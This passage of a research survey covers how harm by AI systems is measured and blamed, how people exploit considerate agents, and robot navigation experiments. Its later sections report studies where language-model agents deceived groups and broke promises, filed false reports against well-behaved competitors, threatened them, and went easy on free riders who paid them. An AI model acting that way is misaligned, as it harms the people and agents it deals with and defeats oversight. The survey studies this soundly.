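Beckers and colleagues argue that Richens and colleagues' method lets a modeller tailor the result by choosing which paths to cut. They also object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the drug sets off a rare allergic reaction, the harm is zero by definition because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in small models. Beckers and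 colleagues accept that the computation is hard in general, but they expect the models that matter for harm to be small.

Some cases need more than a causal model. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Bob is $1 better off than if Alice had not stolen from him, but $1 worse off if we assume Eve would still have stolen nothing. Suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Richens and colleagues point out that the two stories have the same causal model, although intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. An AI system with a perfect causal model would still need a rule for choosing which comparison to use.

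How harm is classified also depends on which alternative actions the model includes. In Beckers and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and the system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a fence without alerting him, and he is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but not "strictly", because the alternative was worse. Bob insists that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. Adding the option of alerting him to the model makes the harm strict. The definition makes clear that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether to include that option, but it doesn't settle who is right.

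### Effects that pass through other people's choices

An AI system's effect often depends on what people do next. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) simulated sepsis treatment with an AI that recommends treatments and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C, the patient dies, and recommending E would probably have prevented the death. That could be because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E with a different one.

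To separate the two explanations, they compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did.
3. The AI acts exactly as in world 2, but the clinician makes the choices from world 1.

The difference between the outcomes in worlds 3 and 2 is the effect that passes through the clinician. An older method that compares only two worlds sometimes found such an effect even when the clinician never overrode the AI.

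The study examined AI recommendations where a change would have had at least an 80% chance of saving the patient. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was high, close to 40% of these changes had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Someone who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the AI's choice of treatment for results that depended largely on how the clinician reacted.

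In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues split the total effect of an action into two parts. In one simulated case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of surviving if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute about 37 percentage points of this to the later choices of the clinician and the AI, and about 45 to changes in the patient's condition. The second part is the gain that would disappear if the clinician and the AI still made the choices that would have followed the override, but the override itself had no effect on the patient's condition.

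Both methods rely on an assumption about how chance events would have turned out in the other worlds. Observations can't confirm it, because models that fit the same data can imply different outcomes in those worlds. In a test with a known true model, a wrong version of the assumption could make the estimates much less accurate. The main patterns in the sepsis simulation persisted under several versions of the assumption.

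### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value is the standard way to divide a harm among the agents that produced it together. Each agent's share is the amount of harm it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose two robots are harmless alone but cause 10 units of harm together. Whichever robot joins first adds 0 and the other adds 10, so each robot's share is 5.

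Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from how much harm each group of agents could have prevented if the others had behaved as they did. They compare the Shapley value with several other rules:

- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could have prevented by itself.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than that group could have prevented.
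- **Average participation**, their own rule, takes each possible group, divides what it could have prevented equally among the members who make a difference, and averages over the groups.

The table applies these rules to two robots and a harm of 10. In the first case, the harm requires both robots, so either could have prevented it. In the second, either robot alone would have caused all of the harm, so both would have had to act differently to prevent it.

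| Rule | Harm requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 each | 5 each |
| Marginal contribution | 10 each | 0 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 10 in total, split in any way | 0 each |
| Average participation | 5 each | 1.7 each |

A fifth rule, the Banzhaf index, always matches the Shapley value for two agents but can assign too much blame in larger groups. Marginal contribution has the same fault as the inaction baseline, because it assigns 20 units of blame for 10 units of harm in the first case and none in the second.

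Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can meet four requirements at once:

- The blame adds up to the whole harm.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- An agent that could have made no difference gets none.
- An agent's blame never rises when it changes its behaviour in a way that reduces the harm.

The Shapley value meets the first three but not the last. Suppose robot B has parked in a corridor where it shouldn't be. If robot A squeezes past, people lose 10. If A takes a detour, they lose 8, wherever B is. If B had stayed out and A had gone straight through, they would have lost nothing. When A squeezes past, its Shapley blame is 1, the average of the loss it could have prevented by itself (2) and the loss it could have prevented once B had moved (0). When A takes the detour, those amounts are 0 and 8, so its blame is 4. A's blame rises even though it reduced the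 harm by working around B's mistake.

Marginal contribution would lower A's blame from 2 to 0, but nobody would be blamed for the remaining loss of 8. Average participation would lower it from 2.3 to 1.3 and assign only 2.7 of the 8 in total. The choice of method therefore depends on the purpose. An investigator may want to account for the whole harm, but a designer who trains robots on Shapley blame can give them an incentive to perform worse. In the researchers' gridworld, an agent that could override another did not get its lowest Shapley blame when it acted on a correct model of the other's behaviour.

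Assigning responsibility by each agent's ability to prevent harm raises a similar problem. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Their Shapley-based rule assigns 0.64 of the responsibility to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both would have failed to stop even if they had braked. The first car gets more because it was better able to prevent the crash. But if its brakes had been as poor as the second car's, its share would have been only 0.32, so a penalty based on this rule alone would reward an owner for neglecting the brakes.

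### Uncertainty about what the others do

Using these rules requires knowing how every agent behaves, but an investigator usually has only an estimate. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically gave some agent too much blame, and that the excess grew with the uncertainty.

They propose that no agent should get more blame just because the investigator doesn't know everyone's policy. The requirement is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator can meet it by calculating an agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest figure. The drawback is that less of the harm is assigned to anyone. In the experiments, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty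 was small. Average participation stayed closest to its result with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. People are harder to predict than robots, so this protection could leave much of the harm unassigned when an AI system affects people.

The records may also be unreliable. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine a tamper-evident log of the commands that machines send one another with a method that assigns degrees of responsibility. They argue that existing methods, which name a single culprit, misrepresent preempted harms, harms with more than one sufficient cause and harms from a failure to act. Their method's error in assigning responsibility was a third of the standard baseline's. However, a log of commands between machines doesn't record why a person acted, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no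 single point of failure.

### Advice that a person freely follows

Suppose an AI assistant advises a farmer to drain a field into a ditch. The farmer thinks it over and agrees, and the water floods a neighbour's cellar, a loss of 10. There is a 30% chance that the farmer would have drained the field without the advice. The methods give different answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm, compared with silence | The assistant did 7 units of harm |
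| Causal analysis of harm | The advice harmed the neighbour, even if the farmer would have drained the field anyway |
| Agent-specific effects | The advice had an effect of 7, all of it through the farmer |
| Shapley value | 3.5 for the assistant, 6.5 for the farmer |

The second result requires a model that distinguishes draining the field on advice from draining it on the farmer's own initiative. The third result depends on who carries out the decision. In the sepsis simulation, the AI's treatment went ahead unless the clinician overrode it, so the effect through a clinician who trusted the AI completely was zero. Similarly, if the assistant controlled the pump and the farmer never overrode it, none of the effect would pass through the farmer, even if the farmer thought about the decision as carefully as when draining the field on advice.

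A side-effect penalty can't simply exclude effects that pass through people's choices, because the assistant would then face no penalty for any advice, including lies. But if the assistant is penalized for everything people do with its advice, it has a reason to withhold true answers or steer people away from choices that are theirs to make. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for tracing outcomes to individual agents, argues that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral or legal blame, which also depends on intent, context and human oversight.

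*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts an expert's mistake as harm caused by the system if the expert would have been right without it. Its method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below a limit the designer chooses. This is practical for tasks with a correct answer, such as classifying an image, because researchers can measure how well experts do alone. But the farmer's decision has no correct answer to check against, and the person who bears the loss isn't the one taking the advice.

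The choice of default can reflect what the assistant owed the neighbour. If the assistant knew about the cellar, the fair comparison may be with advice that included a warning. The expected loss under that default would have been 1 if a warned farmer would have gone ahead only 10% of the time, so the assistant's harm is 9, compared with 7 when the default is silence. Choosing between these figures requires someone to decide whether the assistant had a duty to warn.

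## Game theory of selfish agents taking advantage of considerate ones

Most formulas for avoiding side effects, including those in *Be Considerate*, treat other people's behaviour as fixed. But people adapt, and some will take advantage of an AI system if they know it will give way to them.

### A car that always yields

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict how pedestrians would behave around self-driving cars. It starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model gives way to a human driver but wins against a self-driving car.

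In this example, which uses invented numbers, a pedestrian can either wait 5 seconds for a car to pass or step out in front of it. If the pedestrian steps out, the car can brake and lose 10 seconds, or keep its speed, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. A collision would be as bad as losing 20,000 seconds for the pedestrian and 4,000 seconds for the car. If the car keeps its speed, the expected loss is therefore 20 seconds for the pedestrian and 4 seconds for the car.

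| What happens | Car loses | Pedestrian loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pedestrian steps out, car brakes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pedestrian steps out, car keeps its speed | 4 | 20 | 24 |

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) solves a similar game backwards, starting with the car's decision. If the car's caring coefficient for the pedestrian is α, its loss is 4 + 20α if it keeps its speed and 10 if it brakes, so it brakes when α is above 0.3. A pedestrian who knows α will therefore step out if it is above 0.3 and wait if it is below. If α is above 2, the car would stop even for a pedestrian who was willing to wait, because its loss from making them wait, 5α, would be more than 10.

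At α = 1, the car tries to minimise the total loss. If pedestrians always stepped out, braking would achieve this by reducing the total from 24 to 10. But because pedestrians respond to the car, the total is 10 with this car and 5 with one that gives no weight to their losses.

Pedestrians can quickly learn that cars will brake for them. Stepping out is worthwhile when the chance that the car will keep its speed is below 1 in 4. Suppose a pedestrian estimates that chance as (times a car kept its speed + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). If the first three cars brake, the estimate falls to 1 in 5, and the pedestrian steps out from then on because each car that brakes lowers the estimate further.

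Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that pedestrians now usually yield even where they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. Self-driving cars remove that doubt only if people can recognise them, as The Drive also reports in *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. In the paper's example, if human drivers never braked and all cars looked alike, pedestrians would keep yielding until more than three-quarters of cars were self-driving.

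These pedestrians may not be doing anything wrong. Where they have the right of way, they are only using it. If waiting took them 15 seconds instead of 5, the car would also reduce the total time lost by yielding, from 15 seconds to 10. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or with streets designed for walking.

Another response is to make the car less predictable. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a test of a real vehicle programmed to become more likely to yield as a pedestrian got closer, but always to keep some chance of not yielding. Each of the 27 participants crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts.

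The pedestrians' behaviour fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox think people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a close pass as well as a collision. If so, a car could deter them without a real risk of injury. The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

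### Four ways to take advantage

In the box-making experiment in *Be Considerate*, the first agent brought wood for the second when the first agent's caring coefficient was high enough. A second agent that could adapt might exploit this by refusing to fetch wood. It would then fail without help, so the first agent would bring wood even at a lower coefficient. This tactic works when the first agent uses the expected-value version of the reward, but not when it uses the losses-only version.

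People can exaggerate their losses to get the outcome they prefer. In the noisy corridor example, under the sum rule, Cleo can get the evening cleaning she prefers by reporting scores ten times too high. Under the product rule, she can get it by scoring the morning 0 and noon 1. Under the worst-off rule, Ana can get a morning cleaning by scoring noon and evening 0.

A selfish agent can exploit a considerate one by threatening harm. Suppose a man tells a delivery robot that he will smash his own window, which is worth 50 to him, unless it gives him a parcel worth 20 to its user. With a caring coefficient of 1, a robot using the expected-value version would favour handing over the parcel. Threatening to smash a neighbour's window would work equally well. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the robot incurs no penalty for refusing, because refusing is the same as doing nothing. The pedestrian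 who steps into the road is also threatening self-harm, though mildly.

A selfish owner can gain priority by registering extra agents. Suppose a lift chooses whom to serve first to minimize total loss, and a person would lose 10 by waiting while a delivery robot would lose 2. The person goes first, but if the robot's owner registers ten copies, their combined loss is 20 and they go first instead. Fake agents can exploit any formula that sums over agents, including Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, in which a fake person with no power would count for more than a real one with some. Copies don't affect a rule that prioritizes the worst-off agent, but a single invented agent with a terrible score could control the outcome.

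### Cooperating only with those who cooperate

An agent can protect itself by making its help depend on how others behave. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Researchers usually study it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

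Suppose there is a 70% chance of another round after each one. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish player earns an average of 16.7 by always defecting and 10 by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns only 7.3, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 9.8, and always cooperating still earns 10. The selfish player therefore does best by always cooperating, but only by a small margin. If the chance of another round fell below two-thirds, alternating would earn more than always cooperating.

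Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake changes the pattern. In an endless game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are, and average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. A more forgiving strategy recovers sooner but gives a selfish partner more chances to take advantage.

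Outside simple games, an agent also has to learn what counts as cooperation. It can train one policy on the sum of both agents' rewards and another on its own reward, then switch to the selfish policy when its partner gains by not cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich developed a learned form of tit-for-tat along these lines in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). Their *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) covers cases where the agent can't see everything its partner does and must judge by results, so it may mistake bad luck for a refusal to cooperate.

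Tit-for-tat also needs repeated meetings, and an agent will often never meet a bystander again. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models cooperated much less in repeated games when their partners varied. Two other arrangements worked best. In one, players could hand their decisions to a mediator, which could cooperate on their behalf only if others did the same. In the other, they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Both require the other party to take part, which a pedestrian has little reason to do.

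Agents can also refuse to deal with defectors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation among language-model agents rose from 19% to 85% when they could cut ties with defectors. It also cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts can't cover everything, no mechanism can get selfish agents all the way to the best outcome for the group. Agents that care about the group can reach that outcome, so these defences don't make considerate agents unnecessary.

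### Limiting what a claim can achieve

A cap on how much any one agent's losses can count would stop large exaggerations and threats. With a cap of 10, the man's window counts for less than the parcel, so the robot refuses. But if a robot's shortcut would destroy someone's only supply of insulin, that loss would count as only 10. A cap per agent also doesn't stop anyone from registering more agents. A cap per household would, but a family of six would then have the same cap as someone who lives alone.

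Charging people for protection can remove their incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a robot must block either Ana's doorway, which would cost her $5, or Ben's, which would cost him $3. It protects whoever reports the larger loss and charges that person the amount the other reported. If Ben claims $100, he pays $5 to avoid a $3 loss, so he does better by telling the truth. Second-price auctions use the same principle. The drawback is that a rich person can outbid a poor person who would suffer more.

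Without payments, someone has to check agents' reports. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, half the agents were bad actors, and any agent could have another removed by reporting it. Some of the bad actors had been trained only on bad advice and insecure code, yet they filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three environments, this removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A few bad actors also tried threatening their competitors.

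The most reliable remedy gave each agent a reputation score, which determined how much its reports counted:

(2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

With k = 3, a new agent starts with a score of 0.67, which falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. Because the penalty grows with each false report, an agent can't keep its score high by mixing true reports with false ones.

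An AI system that protects people's options doesn't need to ask how much they mind losing them, so people can't gain by exaggerating. Heitzig and Potham's measure also resists some threats of self-harm, such as a man's threat to smash his own window, because he could keep the window intact if that were his goal. But he could smash someone else's window instead, or throw away his own tools to give a robot more reason to help him. The system would also protect options that nobody wants at the expense of things people care about.

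### Free riders among language models

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) placed a deceptive agent in a group that shared a resource. Each of four agents could either harvest apples for itself or clean up waste for everyone. At least two had to clean in each round to stop the waste from building up. All four were copies of Gemma 3, a small model from 2025, each instructed to be benevolent, deceptive or neutral. The table shows average earnings per round.

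| Group | With messages: lone agent, each of the others | Without messages: lone agent, each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 7.13, 1.38 | 3.76, 2.14 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | 0.79, 3.32 | 1.86, 2.64 |

When agents could send messages, the deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others cleaned more. The others couldn't punish a free rider without letting the waste build up for everyone. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a partner could retaliate directly, the deceptive agent earned 1.63 a round and its benevolent partner earned 1.68.

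A free rider that has no instructions to deceive may be easier to influence. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents chose how much money to put into a shared pool. Copies of Qwen Plus contributed nothing when they played only with each other. But in a group of one Qwen and four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents contributed 99.5% of the time over 20 rounds, without enforcement. The study counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so this figure doesn't show that everyone gave a fair share. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok 3, another frequent free rider, those two drifted towards contributing nothing.

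When one agent has the power to punish, selfish agents can target it too. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five players each received 10 points a round and a leader could fine the others. In some games, a scripted free rider contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point each round. The table shows the group's average earnings per round. If nobody contributed and the leader imposed no fines, the group would earn 50 points.

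| Leader and its instructions | No scripted free rider | Free rider | Free rider, with contributions, offers and fines made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Some of the loss is unavoidable because one player has stopped contributing. For GPT-5.6 Luna leaders pursuing their own earnings, the missing contribution explains most of the 14.8% drop when the record was private. When the record was public, earnings fell by 22%, more than half of which came from everyone else's reactions. The small drop for Claude leaders who put the group first is less impressive because their groups earned little to begin with.

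The two models failed in different ways. Even without the scripted free rider, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders pursuing their own earnings were more lenient toward non-contributors who offered payment, fining them an average of 1.8 points, compared with 7.7 for those who offered none. Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders were not generally more lenient toward non-contributors who offered payment, but they often fined so heavily that the group lost much of what it gained from cooperation.

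### Punishing people who can't reciprocate

The main objection to all these defences is that a vulnerable person can look like an exploiter. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 5 take help without returning it because they are selfish, and 10 because they are ill or very young. An agent that stops helping everyone who gives nothing back will abandon 15 people, 10 of whom did nothing wrong. Similarly, someone with an unusually large loss can seem to be exaggerating.

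One response is to let agents explain themselves. In the two-player game, neutral agents' probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 to 0.22 when they could send messages. But the deceptive agents also used messages to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises.

Another response is to judge agents on their record instead of on one action. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* compared the reputation score with a stricter rule that removed any agent whose report failed a check. In one setting, both removed about the same share of bad agents, but the stricter rule removed roughly twice as many good ones. A reputation score still favours agents with a long history. With k = 3, an agent with ten valid reports falls from 0.92 to 0.75 after one mistake, while a newcomer's score halves.

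It can also be better to tolerate some exploitation. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that the incentives that produce the most cooperation don't always produce the most welfare, because both sides lose something when one punishes the other. In Seyedin and colleagues' games, a manager could spend 1 token to take 3 from a player, which destroyed 4 in total. If a free rider reduces the group's total by 2 tokens a round, that fine is worthwhile only if it stops the free riding for more than two rounds.

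A designer can also limit the defence to withdrawing favours, so that the agent never responds by causing harm. A car might stop letting waiting pedestrians cross first, but it would still brake for anyone in the road. This protects a child who runs out without looking, but a pedestrian who steps out on purpose still gets to cross first.

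## Experiments with robots that move and work around people

Robotics researchers have done the most to build considerate machines and test them with people. Social robot navigation is the problem of getting a robot to its destination without hitting, delaying or upsetting anyone. The people the robot passes are usually bystanders with errands of their own.

### Costs for coming too close

The simplest method adds penalties to the robot's route planning. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, score each possible movement with a weighted sum of three penalties: the squared distance to the robot's goal, intrusion into people's personal space, and leaving the permitted area. The robot predicts where everyone will be over the next few moments, finds the series of movements with the lowest total penalty,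 carries out the first one and plans again. The personal-space penalty is based only on the assumption that people like some room around them, so it doesn't require knowing what anyone wants to do.

CoHAN, a more elaborate planner, also has cost terms for speed and for whether people can see the robot. A robot approaching from behind can startle someone at a distance that would be fine from the front.

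Keeping a robot farther from people isn't always better. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) cites hallway experiments by Pacchierotti and colleagues in which a robot that passed too close invaded people's personal space, but very wide detours looked inefficient.

*Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people met a delivery robot in a straight corridor. The robot either stopped at a set distance, kept to one side all the way, or started in the middle and moved aside. People generally rated stopping worst, although it is the closest of the three to doing nothing, so stopping isn't a safe default. Some were anxious about the robot that kept to one side, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. When the robot waited until it was 2 or 4 metres away to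 move aside, the movement seemed abrupt and people felt less safe. The researchers asked participants to imagine using the delivery service, so people who don't use it may rate the robot lower.

### Planning around someone's day

A robot at home can often avoid people altogether by working where they aren't. Örebro University's *Human-aware task planning for mobile robots* gives the example of cleaning the living room while the resident walks the dog. Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009), in *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, built a system that does this in four steps:

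1. Sensors around the home record what the person is doing, and a program works out which of several predefined daily schedules, called agendas, could explain it.
2. The planner searches through sequences of robot actions and works out where the person would be at each moment under each possible agenda.
3. It rejects any plan that could break an interaction constraint. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the constraint was that the robot and the person must never be in the same room.
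4. If the possible agendas call for different actions, the plan branches according to what the sensors detect.

Cirillo and colleagues tried the full system once, in a test home, with one person who followed one of six agendas from 8 am to 1 pm. The system narrowed the six agendas to two similar ones. When the robot reached the branch in its plan, it chose its next room based on whether the sensors had detected that the person had finished relaxing. The robot completed its plan, but the researchers present this run only as an illustration. They tested the planner more thoroughly, on hundreds of simulated problems, and report that it solves problems of realistic size in a few seconds.

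Unlike an impact penalty, an interaction constraint must hold however dirty a room is. If the person spends all day in the kitchen, the robot leaves the kitchen dirty and cleans the other rooms. How well this protects the person depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The planner assumes that there is one person, that each activity lasts a fixed time and that the day follows a known agenda. If the system detects that the agenda has changed, the robot stops and makes a new plan. The system needs sensors that monitor the person's activities throughout the day, which some people would mind more than having the robot clean around them.

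### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a problem for robots that must move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner tends to rate every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Robots seem to fail to find a path among people because their uncertainty about where people will be grows the further ahead they predict. Suppose a robot knows a person's position to within 0.2 metres, and this margin grows by 0.5 metres for every second it looks ahead. If the person is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, then in four seconds they could be anywhere across its width. A planner that treats all of that space as an obstacle finds no path.

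*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better forecasts of where each person will walk aren't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence, two people walking shoulder to shoulder could leave it no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so the robot has to predict its own path and everyone else's together.

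Trautman's method starts with a probability distribution over the paths that each person, and the robot, might take. It then treats the probability of any combination of paths as proportional to

(product of the paths' separate probabilities) × (product of the spacing factors)

There is one spacing factor for each pair of agents at each moment:

spacing factor = 1 − α × e^(−distance ÷ 2h²)

Here α sets how strongly agents avoid each other, and h sets how much room they leave. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is 1 metre, the factor is 0.01 for two agents in the same spot, 0.64 at 1 metre and 0.87 at 2 metres. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and repeats the calculation.

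Suppose two people approach side by side. If they and the robot all go straight, they collide, so the spacing factors make that combination of paths very improbable. If each person moves slightly aside, each person's own path becomes slightly less probable, but the spacing factors increase far more. The most probable combination therefore has a gap between the two people, and the robot heads for it.

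This works only if people step aside. The formula also has no term for the inconvenience to them. If the robot and the pedestrian are equally likely to make way, the formula ranks the two outcomes equally.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot in a sun hat tried to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. The diners followed no script, though they could read about the robot on signs at the doors. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The table shows how often runs were unsafe.

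| How the robot predicted movement | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Everyone together | 89 | 28% |
| Everyone together, with several possible destinations for each person | 108 | 19% |

A more cautious planner, which moved straight ahead only when the way was clear, had no unsafe runs. But it stopped making progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners in the table failed consistently.

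The 63% figure overstates the danger to people. Many of those failures happened because the robot crept along the walls to avoid the crowd and couldn't steer precisely enough to do it safely. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The experiment shows that expecting people to cooperate can keep a robot from getting stuck. Trautman and colleagues measured safety and the robot's travel time, but not how far diners went out of their way or whether they minded.

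Other methods differ in how much they rely on people to make way for the robot. The robot in *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who might box it in and steers away from the area where that could happen, without assuming that they will cooperate. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address the pedestrians around it to get them to move out of its way.

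### When people don't make way

Stratton and colleagues tested the assumption of cooperation in a tighter space. Their 80 participants worked in pairs, at the University of Michigan or at a laboratory in Toulouse, building towers of coloured blocks at six small tables. The blocks for each tower were on the far side of the room from one another, so the participants kept crossing paths with each other and with a robot that travelled between the tables. Each pair did the task five times, and each time the robot predicted human movement differently:

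- It didn't detect people at all.
- It assumed they would stay where they were.
- It assumed they would keep the same speed and direction.
- It used a neural network trained on recorded human movement.
- It used CoHAN, which assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other.

The researchers recorded how many goals the people and the robot completed per second, how direct their paths were and how suddenly they changed speed. After each trial, participants rated their discomfort and workload.

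The planners that assumed cooperation did no better than simpler ones. Participants often didn't cooperate with the robot in return, and performance suffered. Making the robot navigate more efficiently often made people less efficient and less comfortable. The field's standard measure of prediction accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well the robot performed or what people thought of it.

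The cafeteria results may differ because diners had more reason to make way for an unfamiliar machine than people with towers to finish did. The cafeteria test also didn't collect ratings from the people involved, so it couldn't have shown a conflict between the robot's efficiency and their comfort.

Stratton and colleagues also calculated a team score by averaging a person's productivity with the robot's. Like any sum of rewards, this score doesn't change if the robot completes two more goals by making a person complete two fewer.

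### Showing people what the robot will do

People can cooperate more easily if they know what the robot is about to do. Goyal and colleagues studied legible motion, meaning movement that lets an observer infer the robot's intention quickly and confidently. Their planner models the observer's belief as

P(intention) = e^(−C ÷ λ) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all possible intentions)

where C is how costly the robot's movements would be if it had that intention, and λ is how inattentive the observer is. Suppose the robot's first steps have a cost of 1 if it means to pass on the left and 3 if it means to pass on the right. An attentive observer with λ = 1 is 88% sure that it will pass on the left. A distracted one with λ = 10 is only 55% sure. The planner rewards movements that make the true intention clear early.

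Earlier research on legible motion mostly focused on conveying the robot's destination. In a hallway, people can usually guess the destination but need to know which side the robot will pass on. In the first of two studies, 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, and met the robot head-on each time. People moved more smoothly when the robot's movements signalled the passing side than when its movements signalled the destination, especially if the robot updated its choice as the person moved. Participants also rated that robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with.

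The second study, also with 45 participants, tested the effect of distraction. Legible motion still helped people move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. A researcher could have missed the benefit by using only questionnaires, or overestimated how much people liked the robot by using only movement data.

### Charging a car for inconvenience

A machine that can predict people's reactions can also exploit them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, point out that self-driving cars which plan around other drivers' reactions had started to become aggressive, cutting people off or inching forward at junctions to go first. They propose that the car should minimise

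car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in an alternative)

Here λ is a caring coefficient for the other driver and is unrelated to inattention. As in the losses-only reward from *Be Considerate*, the car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives, which lead to different behaviour when a driver wants to turn right and the self-driving car is approaching from the left. The table uses invented costs for the driver of 2 for turning immediately and 5 for slowing down to let the car pass.

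| Alternative | Driver's cost in the alternative | Inconvenience if the car goes first | What the courteous car did in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 2 | 3 | Let the driver go first |
| The car does all it can to help | 2 | 3 | Let the driver go first |
| The car carries on as before | 5 | 0 | Went first |

The choice of alternative therefore determines who gives way, just as the choice of baseline determines what an impact penalty protects. If the car's behavior is compared with carrying on as before, the car can carry on without penalty, however much that inconveniences others.

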